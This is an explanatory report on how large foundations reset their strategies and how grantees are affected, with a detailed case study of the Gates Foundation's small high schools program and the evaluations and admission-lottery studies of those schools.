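# Strategy resets at large foundations and what happens to their grantees

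## What a strategy reset is and why grantees are exposed to it

A private foundation is a charity that usually holds an endowment, which is invested money from a founder or founding family, and gives some of it away each year as grants to other organizations. Large foundations group their grants into portfolios, each under one program or strategy. Each strategy is based on a theory of change, an account of the steps by which the grants should produce the result the foundation wants. For example, a health foundation might fund forty research teams because it expects better research on local hospitals to lead to better state laws.

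A strategy reset happens when the foundation replaces its priorities, which ends support for a whole group of grantees regardless of how well each one performed. The forty teams may have delivered everything they promised, but the foundation no longer believes that hospital research is the best way to improve state laws, or those laws are no longer its top priority.

### Who decides

The board of trustees holds formal power, but most strategies start elsewhere. The Hewlett Foundation (2021) describes its board, president and staff as a three-legged stool in its guiding principles for the board. The board chooses the president, approves the overall budget and makes the final decisions, in a manner the principles call "responsive rather than proactive." The president is the main architect of the agenda. The staff supply the expertise, especially the program officers, who run the portfolios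 and deal with grantees. Proposals are normally shaped to win the board's assent before they reach it, so a board can go for years seldom needing to overrule one.

Foundations routinely review their strategies. Hewlett's board looks at the progress of its grantmaking strategies every November when it authorizes a budget, according to *Letter from President Larry Kramer*. Boards also control how much money is available for grants. Of the 31 foundation chief executives interviewed for the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Foundation Governance Today* (2026), 35 percent suggested that their board could help more by releasing more of it.

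Where the donor is alive and active, the donor's view can settle the matter whatever the organization chart looks like.

Grantees usually know their program officer best, but that officer may have little say in whether the program continues. Bell, Teleki and Vazquez (2026), who write as foundation staff, concede in *When Shift Happens, What Does It Mean for Philanthropy to Leave Well?* that the people who must announce exit decisions to grantees often cannot see how those decisions are made or have no control over them.

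### How a grant runs, and where the obligation stops

The Brinson Foundation's *Grantseekers* page describes a typical path to a grant. A program officer contacts a promising applicant, due diligence follows, the foundation invites a formal application, and staff write a recommendation for the board, which alone can approve the grant. The foundation and the grantee then sign an agreement that sets the amount, purpose and dates.

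In the Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms and Conditions* for project grants, for example, payments depend on reports and milestones that the foundation has approved. The agreement ends on a stated date, and the grantee must then return any unspent money or use it as the foundation directs. The foundation may stop paying early if it is dissatisfied with progress, if the grantee's leadership, control or tax status changes, or if the grantee breaks the agreement. The sample doesn't list a change in the foundation's own priorities among these grounds, though the list is not exhaustive. Under terms like these, a reset harms grantees mainly when their grants come up for renewal.

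Foundations decide each renewal anew. The Altman Foundation asks grantees who want continuous funding to submit their final report 10 to 12 weeks before the grant ends. If the foundation decides after receiving the report, a grantee can have less than three months of funding left when it learns that it was turned down.

Funders write grant agreements that leave them free not to renew. A grant agreement in the files of the City of Everett provides that the funder has no obligation to give additional support for this or any other project, and limits the funder's liability to the grant itself. Law Insider's *Common use of Additional Support Clause in Contracts* collects near-identical wording from several other agreements, which also provide that the grant sets no precedent for further support. The Gates terms also override any earlier agreement on the same subject, so a grantee has little to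 enforce if a program officer once spoke of a long partnership. A grant scheduled over several years may still bind the funder for only one. Under the Charles Koch Foundation's *CKF Grant Agreement* (2021), a university submits a new request each year, and the foundation owes nothing if it turns the request down.

Grants have been getting somewhat longer and less restricted. *Flexible, Reliable Funding* (2025), a survey report from Grantmakers for Effective Organizations (GEO), found that 87 percent of funders gave at least some multiyear grants, up from 79 percent in 2017. Over the same period, the median share of grant budgets going to general operating support, which a grantee may spend on anything within its mission, rose from 20 to 38 percent. Multiyear grants for general operating support used to be rare. In the decade before the pandemic, they made up 12.4 percent of the total among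 the foundations studied by the Center for Effective Philanthropy (2020).

Funding relationships often last far longer than any of these contracts. One foundation told the data organization Candid, for *Where do foundations stand on multiyear funding*, that it guarantees no grant from one year to the next, yet it has funded most of its grantees for more than 20 years. A director who has received a grant every year for 20 years will hire staff and sign a lease in the expectation of another. This exposes the grantee to a reset, because the foundation has not committed to the money the director is relying on. An organization's runway, the time it can keep operating on money it holds or has been promised, does not include renewals it only expects.

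### What a reset is not

An exit is the process by which a funder leaves a field, a program or a grantee, from the decision to the last payment. Exits are everywhere. *Conceptualizing responsible exits in conservation philanthropy* (2023) describes them as near-constant in that field, because foundations there make so many time-limited grants. Most have other causes than a reset:

- When a foundation declines to renew one grantee for poor work, it judges that organization and leaves the rest of the portfolio standing.
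- With a planned end date, grantees know from the start roughly when the money will stop.
- A foundation that spends itself out of existence ends all its programs and puts no new strategy in their place.
- Misconduct is a matter between the funder and one grantee, and the MacArthur Foundation's *Grant Agreement Provisions* give it a separate procedure that can end in suspended payments or termination.
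- In a withdrawal after public controversy, the funder is protecting its reputation, and it may still believe in the work.
- Government pressure works through fear of lawsuits or official intervention, which some chief executives described to the Center for Effective Philanthropy in 2025 as a source of strain with their boards.

### Four triggers

Foundations most like to explain a reset by citing evaluation results, because this implies that someone checked whether the strategy was working. The MacArthur Foundation's *Design/Build* (2017), an internal guide to strategy, provides for "go/no-go" decision points and lists a lack of results among the things that can move a strategy into its ending stage. A strategy that reaches its goals early is also a candidate for closure.

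A new president is another common trigger. David La Piana, a consultant to nonprofits, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that shifts away from a field are inevitable, partly because "new leaders bring in different ideas." The Ford Foundation's overhauls under successive presidents are the best-known examples.

A living donor can change course faster than any board. In 2019 Sara Miller McCune, the founder of the publisher SAGE, shut down the foundation behind the magazine *Pacific Standard*. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, an Inside Philanthropy article, reports that the announcement came on August 7 and publication ended on August 16. The official explanation was that SAGE needed the money for its core business. The editor, Nicholas Jackson, wrote that the magazine's backers had repeatedly praised its performance and promised a long-term commitment. This was not a full reset, because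 it involved one grantee rather than a portfolio, but it shows how little notice a grantee can get when a donor changes their mind.

The last trigger is the expiry of a time limit. A planned end becomes a reset when the foundation uses the date to leave the subject rather than just close one round of work. In 2015 MacArthur began making "Big Bets," large, time-limited strategies, and it scheduled four of them to finish between 2023 and 2026: nuclear challenges, Nigeria, criminal justice and climate. In *Changing with the World Around Us*, John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, stressed that the limits had been there from the outset, unlike in the foundation's earlier departures from longstanding programs. The MacArthur Foundation's *New Work* page rules out reinstating a finished strategy or making new work a direct extension of the old, so grantees had no prospect of a second Big Bet on the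 same subject.

These triggers tend to arrive together, as they did at MacArthur. Julia Stasch, Palfrey's predecessor, was a new leader who also brought in the time limits and the demand for measurable results. By the time she left in 2019, the foundation was winding down 13 areas of work, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*. A program that closed in those years could have closed because of weak results, the new president or the new time limits.

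Asking foundations why they exit does not help much. Behrens and Gordillo (2019), in *Foundation Exits*, surveyed members of the association Independent Sector, and the 17 foundations that completed the survey most often attributed their exits to changes in finances, leadership or funding priorities. The sample is tiny, and "our priorities changed" comes close to restating the event. Better evidence would be a case in which a new president closed an inherited program that had good results, or one in which a bad evaluation led a president who stayed to close a program. Dates can also help, because a decision made before an evaluation cannot have been caused by it.

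### End, exit and legacy at MacArthur

The MacArthur Foundation is one of the few foundations that have publicly described how they end strategies. *Ending*, its list of guiding questions for staff, treats "ending" as the final stage of any strategy and offers three ways to handle it. It uses "exit" in a narrower sense than the general one.

| Form | When staff use it | Time attached |
|---|---|---|
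| End | Stopping will not cause catastrophic disruption to networks, infrastructure or projects, or a time-limited call for proposals is running out naturally | Notice of about a year |
| Exit | The strategy has used up its time and budget, reached its goals or gone off course | A plan that may run two to three years |
| Legacy | The foundation wants to secure the progress made, spread the lessons, prepare the ground for other funders or manage the risks of its own departure | A final phase of two to five years |

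Only the first of these periods is strictly notice. The other two are the time the foundation takes to leave, during which it may still make grants. These can include tie-off grants, which are final grants meant to give a grantee time to find other money or close in an orderly way. An exit or legacy phase may also include a capstone, a last, time-limited round of work meant to leave the field stronger. For example, the MacArthur Foundation planned a capstone to support professional midwives in Mexico as it withdrew from population and reproductive health.

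Staff must also write an exit paper that lists active grants, flags those that have lasted ten years or more, and separately assesses the risks to grantees and to the area of work. None of this gives grantees any rights. The one-year track also depends on staff correctly judging that nobody will be badly hurt, and La Piana estimates that an organization often needs two years or more to replace lost funds or restructure.

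### A current case

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, the largest American philanthropy devoted to health, is closing four research programs at the end of December 2026: Evidence for Action, Health Data for Action, Policies for Action and Systems for Action. Together they supported more than 300 research grants. On its *Signature Research Programs* page, the foundation credits the programs with influencing policy across the country, thanks them for a decade of work and reports no failure. It says it reviewed its history of funding research, looked at other grantmaking models, consulted people in the field and wanted to bring in new voices. It concluded that it had to build something new rather than reshape what it had.

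The closures take place in 2026, but the decision came earlier. Systems for Action's *Funding Opportunities* page shows that the program released its last call for proposals on January 15, 2025, with the closing date already set. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *2025 Call for Proposals* (2025) told applicants to treat the grants as preparation for seeking money from other funders. The year before, according to the philanthropy watchdog NCRP, the foundation had pledged to put dismantling structural racism at the center of its mission. The foundation's own account mixes two possible explanations for the decision, a review of past work and a change in values. A change of leader cannot explain it, because Richard Besser was president throughout.

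This is a gentle reset by the standards of the field. Applicants had almost two years' notice. Existing grants remain secure, and any still running will pass to a program officer at the foundation. One of the four, Evidence for Action, was still adding grantees this spring. Its *May 2026 Newsletter* (2026) introduced a final seven, whose grants total nearly $3 million.

There is also a successor program, and current grantees may apply to it, but the terms have changed. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *From Insight to Action* (2026), the first call under the new program, offers up to $8 million for about 20 projects. Applicants must show a community partnership at least two years old, and one of the lead investigators must come from a community-based organization. The call also shifts away from research that mainly describes a problem. A university team without such a partner cannot qualify,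 even if it has spent ten years analyzing health data to a high standard.

### The two shares that determine the harm

The harm a reset does to a grantee depends first on how much of the grantee's income the funder supplies. Take an organization that spends $2 million a year, holds $500,000 in reserve and gets 60 percent of its income from its largest funder. If that funder leaves, the organization loses $1.2 million a year, and its reserve covers the gap for five months. If the funder had supplied 10 percent, the reserve would cover the gap for two and a half years, about as long as La Piana thinks it often takes to find new money. Funders watch for this risk among their own grantees. MacArthur's agreement, for example, requires a grantee to report promptly when another significant funder gives notice that it is stopping.

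The funder's share of the whole field's income matters for a different reason, because it determines how much more other funders must give to replace the lost grants. If a departing funder supplied a fraction *f* of the field's money, the remaining sources must raise their giving by *f*/(1 − *f*) to keep the total unchanged. If the fraction is 10 percent, they must give about 11 percent more, which a few sympathetic foundations might manage. If it is 50 percent, they must double their giving. The nuclear security field faced this problem when MacArthur left. In such a field, even a grantee that got only 5 percent of its income from the departing funder is exposed, because other organizations that lost grants will now apply to the funders that supply the remaining 95 percent of its income.

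## How the Gates Foundation started and stopped funding small high schools

From 2000 to 2008, the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, the world's largest private foundation, tried to improve American high schools mainly by making them smaller. It then concluded that teaching mattered more than size and shifted its funding toward teaching.

### Why small schools

In March 2000 the foundation pledged $350 million over three years to improve American schools. The pledge heavily emphasized classroom technology and schools in Washington, the foundation's home state, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates Foundation Pledges $350-Million to Improve Public-School Education* (2000). School size became the main focus within months. In September the foundation announced 11 grants worth $56 million to create and popularize smaller schools, as Gewertz (2000) reported in Education Week.

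Tom Vander Ark, a former school superintendent who ran the education program, cited research suggesting that students do better in small schools. Fortune later explained that the schools with the worst graduation rates tended to be big. The foundation reasoned that closer contact with teachers would keep more students from dropping out. *The Human Cost* (Rondy, 2011) quotes Bill Gates explaining the idea on National Public Radio. He said that any adult who passes a student in the hall should know the student's name and whether they ought to be somewhere else. Many of the small schools had 400 students or fewer.

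The foundation expected that a school would need extra money only while it reorganized, and would then run at the same cost per student as before. It also hoped other schools would copy the good ones. Gates later said the foundation had worked with 8 percent of schools in the hope that the lessons would reach the other 92 percent.

### How big the program was

Most accounts of the program use the Gates Foundation's own figures of about $2 billion and 2,600 schools in 45 states and the District of Columbia. In *All Students Ready for College, Career and Life*, a review of its work from 2000 to 2008, the foundation reported spending $2 billion, reaching at least 781,000 students and "opening or improving 2,602 schools."

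The education historian Diane Ravitch, in Rediff's *Bill Gates and his silver bullet* (2008), and Rondy, in Milwaukee Magazine, both reported this as 2,600 new schools. The true number of new schools must be much lower, because the foundation also paid to break up large existing schools. According to Rethinking Schools' *The Gates Foundation and Small Schools*, the foundation's plans included 1,500 schools by 2005, and about half of those funded so far were new and half were conversions.

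The $2 billion also overstates spending on small schools, because it covers all of the foundation's work on high schools. The Education Week article *Gates Learns to Think Big* (Robelen, 2006) reports that grants for advocacy grew from about $276,000 in 2002 to nearly $57 million in 2005, about a quarter of that year's giving. It also cites Vander Ark's estimate that the foundation supplied about a quarter of all private giving to American schools. If the foundation had left education, other donors would have had to give a third more to replace its grants. But public spending on schools was far larger than private giving, at about $536 billion in 2004–05, so an ordinary public school that lost its Gates grant still had its main source of income.

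### New schools and broken-up schools

A new small school could choose its own teachers and build its own routines. The foundation wanted no more than 100 students in each grade. In a conversion, a district split an existing large high school, along with its staff and students, into several units with varying degrees of independence, often in the same building.

By 2006 Vander Ark had concluded that starting new schools was more promising than converting existing ones. David Marshak (2010) went further in an Education Week opinion piece, *Why Did the Gates Small-High-Schools Program Fail?* He argued that small schools had worked and conversions had failed, because veteran teachers resisted a plan imposed on them. He wrote that the foundation had ignored warnings about this and wasted more than a billion dollars on conversions. That sum looks too high, because the foundation had committed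 about $1.3 billion to all its high school work by late 2006, and conversions were only about half of the schools. His distinction is still important, because a failed conversion is little evidence of whether a new small school would have failed.

Most of the money reached schools through intermediaries, nonprofits that received a large grant, helped districts open or redesign schools, and passed on start-up funds. Six of the foundation's ten largest high school grantees on Robelen's 2006 list were intermediaries, and together they had received about $241 million. New Visions for Public Schools in New York had received $52 million and the KnowledgeWorks Foundation in Ohio $41 million.

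The intermediaries worried about money early on. The foundation's own evaluators reported in April 2004 that some had resigned themselves to raising outside money for their schools indefinitely, and that one aimed to raise $1,000 per pupil per year. Staff at Aspire, a charter school network, told the evaluators that they would open no more schools until they found a high school model that could cover its own costs. Jim Shelton, a program director at the foundation, replied in Rethinking Schools that most of the schools could support themselves once they were full, if they gave up extras such as a football field. The assumption that schools would return to normal costs was already in doubt more than four years before Gates announced the change of strategy.

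### How sudden the end was

The foundation took about four years to change course, and much of the change was public. Vander Ark said that from 2004 it paid more attention to whole districts. In June 2006, Melinda Gates told Business Week that the foundation had been naive when it started. That October, Robelen reported that it was distancing itself from the "small schools" label, though it was still starting many such schools.

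The same month, Education Week reported that the foundation had halted its main evaluation (Viadero, 2006, *Foundation Shifts Tack on Studies*). The American Institutes for Research and SRI International had been following a sample of schools since 2001 in what was meant to be an eight-year study, but the foundation told them in 2005 that it would end the study early. Vander Ark said the sample no longer resembled the schools the foundation was funding, and he planned to replace the study with a database of all the schools it funded. Michael Kirst of Stanford objected that changes like those at the schools take five to ten years to show their full effects, and most of the schools in the study had been making them for three or four. Becky Smerdon, one of the study's lead researchers, thought it was a good time to stop because the foundation was already shifting its focus to teaching and learning.

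A grantee who read the trade press therefore had at least two years' warning that the foundation was losing faith in making schools smaller. But grantees couldn't tell from these articles whether a particular grant would be renewed, and new schools kept opening, including Carmen High School in Milwaukee in August 2007.

Many grants also reached their planned end just as the foundation announced its new strategy. Education Week's *Major Gates Foundation Grants To Support Small High Schools* (2004) lists five-year grants made in 2003 to organizations in Milwaukee, Texas, Oregon, Indianapolis and North Carolina, among others. These grants were due to end in 2008, so the foundation could change course simply by not renewing them.

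Disappointing evidence explains the foundation's turn away from small high schools better than new leadership does. The shift began in 2004, when Vander Ark was still in charge and the first evaluation reports were coming in. Vicki Phillips took over the education program in August 2007, Bill Gates left full-time work at Microsoft in the summer of 2008, and Jeff Raikes became chief executive that September. These changes may explain how far the 2008 strategy went, but they came too late to explain why the shift began.

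### What Gates said

On November 11, 2008, the foundation hosted about 130 people in Seattle, including school superintendents, union leaders and the heads of nonprofits it funded. Gates (2008), in *Forum on Education in America*, began by saying that most of the new small schools had disappointing results in the first four years, scoring below their districts' averages in reading and math. He blamed the poor results of conversions partly on schools that had agreed to change and then refused to remove ineffective staff or make their courses harder.

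Bill Gates praised the new small schools in New York City for raising graduation rates, but said their students were no more ready for college than other students in the city. The program had always aimed to improve both graduation rates and college readiness, but in 2008 he gave much more weight to readiness.

He also said that other schools had largely failed to copy the successful ones. The Gateses repeated this that December in a letter to President-elect Obama, now in the Obama Presidential Library's *Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation* (2022) file. They wrote that skeptics could dismiss a good school's results by saying its students were different, and recommended studies based on admission lotteries to answer that objection.

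This last reason applied even to schools that performed well. YES College Prep in Houston had got all its graduates into four-year colleges for eight years running, but it hadn't changed how most other schools worked. Bill Gates's father, William H. Gates Sr., made the same point in his February 2009 *Education Grantee Convening Speech*. He thanked grantees for showing what great schools should look like, then told them that the foundation had seen no sign that a great model would lead a whole district to reform.

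Dan Grego, who led the Milwaukee effort, thought the foundation had given up too early. The timing supports him, at least on student results. Only a handful of the schools opened in 2001–02, while 150 opened in fall 2003 and 250 in fall 2004. A school that opened in 2004 with only ninth-graders would have graduated its first class in spring 2008, a few months before the announcement. His objection is weaker on whether other schools would copy successful ones, because schools like YES had been getting good results for years.

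Gates returned to the subject in January 2009 in his first annual letter, *2009 Annual Letter from Bill Gates* (Gates, 2009). He wrote that many of the small schools had not significantly improved achievement and that on college readiness "in most cases, we fell short." He also promised to keep paying for more schools based on the models that had worked best, almost all of them charter schools, which are publicly funded but free of many district rules. So the foundation kept supporting the charter networks it admired but stopped treating school size as its main way to change public high schools. Gates did not offer tie-off grants to the other small schools in either the speech or the letter.

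### Where the money went next

The new strategy had three parts: common academic standards, better teaching, and new technology and school designs to help struggling students. In *Forum on Education in America*, Phillips (2008) promised up to $500 million over five years for research and data. She promised another $500 million for a handful of "deep dive" sites, where school districts and charter networks would try ways to measure, reward and improve teaching. The foundation started a separate program to help more low-income students finish college.

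Phillips called the change an evolution. This was fair for the foundation, which was still trying to prepare poor students for college. But intermediaries that specialized in opening small schools could not easily become experts in measuring teachers, so the foundation's continued spending on education did not help them.

Reactions at the Seattle meeting were mostly warm. Kati Haycock, who ran the advocacy group Education Trust, told Education Week that she had arrived a little skeptical and left impressed. But her group and many of the others present had received Gates money, according to *Strategy Retooled at Gates* (Education Week, 2008). Three years earlier, one person had told Rethinking Schools anonymously that they would avoid criticizing the foundation in public because they wouldn't mind some of its money. Praise from grantees and would-be grantees is weak evidence that they welcomed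 the change.

### Milwaukee

In 2003 the foundation gave Milwaukee $17.25 million over five years to redesign seven large high schools and develop about 40 small ones. Rondy followed the effort through early 2011. Grego's team and its partners reviewed 109 proposals, and 42 schools opened. Most were affiliated with Milwaukee Public Schools, and 12 were private.

Some of the problems began long before the funding ended. In the summer of 2003 the district rushed to create seven schools without the training that Grego's organization provided. It split North Division, academically the worst high school in the state, into three schools in one building, and two of them failed. It also assigned students to specialized schools they had not chosen. William Andrekopoulos, the superintendent at the time, later conceded that these assignments were sometimes bad matches and said that a new school needs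 about 24 months of training and planning.

By February 2011, 19 of the 42 schools had closed. The loss of Gates money may not explain all 19 closures, because it was a fairly small part of the schools' funding. The grants averaged $843 per pupil. Private schools that took publicly funded vouchers received $6,442 per pupil from the state, charter schools $7,775, and the district about $13,000. A grant of average size would be about 12 percent of a voucher school's combined public and Gates money, 10 percent of a charter school's and 6 percent of a district school's.

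A loss of that size can still close a school with very few students. The Milwaukee Learning Laboratory and Institute had 173 students and nine teachers. The share of its sophomores who were proficient was well above the district average in all five subjects tested. The staff decided to close the school when it faced a budget cut that would have eliminated two teachers, and it closed in June 2010. The district was short of money because of pension and health costs for retired teachers, and its new superintendent was less interested in small schools. Any of these might have been enough to close a school that size.

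One of the most successful schools survived by growing. Reagan, a college preparatory school, had more than 1,000 students by 2011.

### The networks that survived

Several networks of small schools were still running more than a year after the announcement. Marshak describes three of them, and Education Week listed in 2004 what the foundation had given each.

| Network | Gates grants by 2004 | Size in February 2010 |
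|---|---|---|
| Big Picture Learning | $15.9 million | 34 high schools in 17 states |
| EdVisions | $8.9 million | 47 high schools in 12 states |
| High Tech High | $10.2 million | 5 high schools in the San Diego area |

Schools in such networks can stay open after a grant ends because they run mostly on public money tied to enrollment. The network's central office is at greater risk because it depends on fees or donors.

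High Tech High is a poor test of whether a network can manage without Gates's money, because Gates praised it in both 2008 and 2009 and said he would keep funding the best models. Big Picture and EdVisions are better tests, since he named neither as a success. But 15 months is a short time, and Marshak picked these three networks because they supported his case that small schools work, so he would not have listed one that had collapsed.

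### NC New Schools

The foundation's work in North Carolina began with an $11 million grant in 2003 to support 40 to 45 new and redesigned high schools. NC New Schools, the nonprofit that grew out of this effort, eventually received $26 million from Gates. It also received state matching money and school district fees, and in 2014 it won a $20 million federal grant. It had expanded into four other states by the time it suddenly closed in April 2016.

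Jeffrey Corbett, the president of its board, said that growth had outpaced funding and caused cash-flow problems. The federal grant contributed to them because the government paid only after the work was done. An organization that does $400,000 of such work a month and waits three months to be paid needs $1.2 million from other sources while it waits.

In Nonprofit Quarterly (2016), Martin Levine and Ruth McCambridge put much of the blame on the Gates Foundation, arguing that its withdrawal had left the organization unprotected and that the effects took a while to arrive. But they dated Bill Gates's admission of disappointment to 2014, and he made it in November 2008. Their date makes the closure seem to follow the reset by about two years, when the gap was more than seven.

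In those years NC New Schools found other funders, entered new states and took on a federal grant that it could not afford to carry. Its board had time to adjust and chose to expand. A steady grant from Gates, paid in advance, might well have covered the gap in 2016. To that extent the reset left the organization weaker, though a similar grant from any other large donor might also have covered the gap. Rapid growth and late payments explain the closure better than the reset does, but that judgment could change if the organization's yearly accounts showed that it never replaced the Gates money and had been running down its reserves since 2008.

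### Who paid for the change

Intermediaries and network offices stood to lose income and staff. Districts still had to run the small schools, which often cost more per student than large ones. Rethinking Schools cites a New York study, using 1995–96 data, in which schools with fewer than 600 students spent about 23 percent more per student than schools with more than 2,000. In a later study, the extra cost was 18 percent in Denver and 3 percent in Seattle. When the grants ended, a district could pay this difference itself, let its small schools grow, or merge them.

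Students had the least say. Those whose school closed had to finish somewhere else, without the teachers who knew them, although small schools were supposed to provide that familiarity. The program had already harmed other students while it was growing, because large high schools in New York became more crowded as small ones opened around them. Enrollment at A. Philip Randolph High School rose 48 percent in two years. This crowding should not be counted among the effects of ending the program.

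It is harder to work out how many of these losses would have happened anyway, because nobody could observe the same 42 Milwaukee schools with another five years of Gates money. Marty Lexmond, who oversaw the small schools for the district, had expected some of them to fail from the start. The recession also squeezed school budgets everywhere just as the grants ran out. The evaluation that the foundation stopped in 2006 was probably the best chance of an answer. It began in 2001 and was designed to track more than 70 schools for eight years, including ordinary large ones for comparison, so it would still have been collecting data when the money began to run out.

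## What evaluations and admission lotteries found about the small schools

In November 2008, Bill Gates announced that most of the foundation's new small schools had disappointing results. The best studies of the schools, published between 2010 and 2026, found that those in New York City raised graduation rates and college enrollment. It is less clear whether small schools did so elsewhere, or whether the foundation could have known about the New York gains in 2008.

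### Why small schools crowd both ends of a ranking

The statistician Howard Wainer thought the case for small schools rested on a mathematical mistake. Supporters had noticed that small schools were unusually common among the best performers. In *The Most Dangerous Equation*, Wainer (2007) replied that this would be true even if size made no difference, because an average over few students varies more than an average over many.

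The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of individual students' scores (how widely they spread around the average) and *n* is the number of students. Suppose that every school in a state teaches equally well, that students average 500 points on a test, and that σ is 100 points. The standard error is then 10 points (100/√100) for a school with 100 students and 2.5 points (100/√1,600) for a school with 1,600. About 16 percent of the small schools will average above 510 by luck alone, but only about one in 30,000 of the large schools will. If the state ranks 100 schools of each size together, the top ten and the bottom ten will almost certainly all be small schools.

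Students at the same school share teachers and neighborhoods, so large schools also differ from one another, but small schools are still overrepresented among both the best and the worst results. Wainer and Harris Zwerling looked at fifth-grade scores in 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. The smallest 3 percent of schools made up 12 percent of the top 50 and 18 percent of the bottom 50, and overall there was no relation between size and scores. In eleventh grade, students at larger schools did better, which Wainer attributed to a broader curriculum and more specialized teachers. Gelman (2005) published a similar example from Alex Tabarrok on his statistics blog. North Carolina gave awards to the schools whose scores improved most, and the smallest tenth of schools had won the highest honors 27 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for the largest tenth. The worst results also came from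 the smallest schools.

Wainer concluded that the foundation had spent more than a billion dollars on a theory based on ignorance of this equation. That goes too far, because the theory of change that foundation officials described in 2001 did not depend on a ranking. *Mapping the Terrain* (Shear and Smerdon, 2003) records their explanation. The officials argued that large urban high schools were anonymous and expected too little of their students, and they drew on research about how people learn.

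The earlier research on small schools had other weaknesses. *The impact of Chicago's small high school initiative* (Barrow, Schanzenbach and Claessens, 2015) describes it as mostly correlational, and half the studies in a 1996 review had found no effect. Wainer's argument removes one bad reason for opening small schools, but it doesn't show that they fail. A plot of scores against enrollment doesn't account for who attends each school, and a school that keeps students who would otherwise have dropped out may lower its eleventh-grade average.

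### The five-year evaluation

SRI International and the American Institutes for Research, whose study the foundation cut short, published their main results in September 2008, two months before Gates's announcement. *Contrasting Paths to Small-School Reform* (Shear, Means and colleagues, 2008) drew on data from more than 100 schools backed by 22 grantees. The researchers surveyed students and teachers, visited schools, obtained district records, and had experienced teachers from other schools grade samples of tenth-grade assignments and student work. They compared new schools with ordinary large high schools. For converted schools, they mostly compared surveys and classwork from before and after the split.

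| Measure | New small schools, compared with large schools | Converted schools |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Higher in three of four districts | No significant difference |
| Promotion to the next grade | Higher in both districts with data | No significant difference |
| English classwork | 44% of moderate or better quality, against 29% | Better than before the split |
| Math classwork | Under 20% of moderate or better quality in both | Worse than before the split |
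| Test scores | Higher in one of four districts, equal in three | Equal to those in other nonselective schools |

Students in converted schools also became less engaged. Shear and colleagues suggested that splitting the schools had disrupted familiar programs before the teaching had improved.

The results for new schools are better than Gates's speech suggests. He said that most of the small schools scored below their districts' averages, while the evaluators found that new schools did as well as large ones or better. Both can be true, because the evaluators adjusted for students' backgrounds and their scores before high school. A school whose students arrive far behind can teach them as well as any other school in the district and still score below the district average.

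The evaluation had two serious limits. First, its latest test scores were from 2003–04, when the oldest new schools were only in their third year. Most had not yet graduated a class, so the evaluators could not say whether students finished high school or went to college. Second, many students had chosen to attend the new schools. Families that seek out an unproven school may be unusually motivated, and earlier test scores only partly capture that motivation.

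Other evidence from before the exit was less favorable. Barbara Schneider and two colleagues at Michigan State University found no significant advantage in smaller high schools for urban and minority students, according to Education Week's *Study Questions Push for Smaller High Schools* (2006).

### How an admission lottery becomes an experiment

Admission lotteries deal with the problem of motivation. In New York, every eighth-grader lists up to 12 high schools in order of preference, and a central system assigns the seats. Many small schools sort applicants into priority groups. If a school runs out of seats partway through a group, the system uses random numbers to choose who in that group gets in.

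*Small High Schools and Student Achievement* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Hu and Pathak, 2013) uses the Bronx Theatre High School as an example. Among students who had attended an information session, the school gave first priority to those from the Bronx and second priority to those from the rest of the city. If everyone in the first group gets in and the seats run out within the second, chance alone decides who in the second group gets a seat, which makes that group an experiment. Its students all wanted the school and took the same trouble to apply. With enough students, those offered a seat and those not offered one will be alike on average in every way, including motivation, so any later difference between them comes from the offer.

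Some lottery winners enroll elsewhere, and some losers get into a small school another way. Researchers correct for this by dividing the difference in results between winners and losers by the difference in their rates of attending a small school. For example, if winning the lottery raises the graduation rate by 4 percentage points and the share of students attending a small school by 40 points, then attending raises graduation by 4/0.4, or 10 points. This estimate applies to the students whose choice of school depended on the lottery.

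### Results in New York

Between 2002 and 2008, New York closed 23 large high schools with graduation rates below 45 percent and opened 216 small ones, according to *Sustained Positive Effects on Graduation Rates*, by the nonprofit research firm MDRC. MDRC has studied the 123 new schools that did not select students by academic record and found usable admission lotteries at 84 of them, covering more than 12,000 students.

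Its first report came out in June 2010. By then, philanthropists had largely abandoned small schools, according to *N.Y.C. Study* (Viadero, 2010). In the third report, published in 2013, the four-year graduation rate was 70.4 percent for small-school students and 60.9 percent for similar students elsewhere (Chalkbeat, *Report again finds graduation rate gains at city's small schools*).

The Gates Foundation paid for MDRC's research, so it is useful that Abdulkadiroğlu and his colleagues reached similar results with a different method and sample. They studied 108 of 151 eligible programs and found that attending a small school raised the graduation rate by 9 percentage points and college enrollment by 7. Students also scored higher on all five of the main Regents exams, the state tests required for graduation. Some schools may have graded these exams too generously, but when the researchers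 left out schools that city auditors had flagged, the gain in graduation was slightly larger.

The researchers also tested the foundation's idea that small schools work because the adults there know the students. New York's annual school survey asks students whether most adults they see at school know their name or who they are, and the small schools scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher than the schools attended by students who lost the admission lotteries. But the small schools offered fewer classes and activities, and a larger share of their teachers left each year (28 percent, compared with 19 percent).

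Another of MDRC's main findings is that the small schools cost less per graduate. Unterman (2015), who led much of the research, explains that more students graduated and fewer needed a fifth year. Cost per graduate is roughly the cost per student divided by the graduation rate. With graduation rates of 70.4 percent at small schools and 60.9 percent for the comparison group, a small school could spend almost 16 percent more per student before each graduate cost more. The 23 percent spending gap in the older New York study would have eliminated this advantage. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues, however, found that lottery winners and losers attended schools that spent similar amounts per student.

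### Were the students ready for college?

The lottery evidence partly supports Gates's complaint that New York's small schools had not made students readier for college. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found no gain in SAT scores or in the share of students who met the city university's math standard. But the share who met its reading and writing standard rose 9 percentage points from a base of 31 percent. More students also went to four-year colleges, mostly public ones.

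The long-term results are also mixed. Four years after high school, more of the students from small schools were still in college, but MDRC found no clear effect on how many had finished, according to Chalkbeat's *New York City's experiment with small high schools* (2019). MDRC's latest follow-up, *Long-Term Findings Show New York City's Small High Schools Boost Postsecondary Enrollment* (2026), covers 16,000 students for six years after they were due to graduate. Small schools raised immediate college enrollment by 9.5 percentage points and four-year degrees by 2.5 points. They had no effect on employment or earnings, though MDRC cautions that many of the students were still in school.

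The 2.5-point gain in four-year degrees is fairly large relative to the comparison group's rate. FutureEd's *Small Schools' Long-Term Effects on Student Outcomes* reports that almost 15 percent of small-school students earned four-year degrees, compared with 12 percent of the comparison group. More small-school students started community college, but about 10 percent of each group earned a two-year degree.

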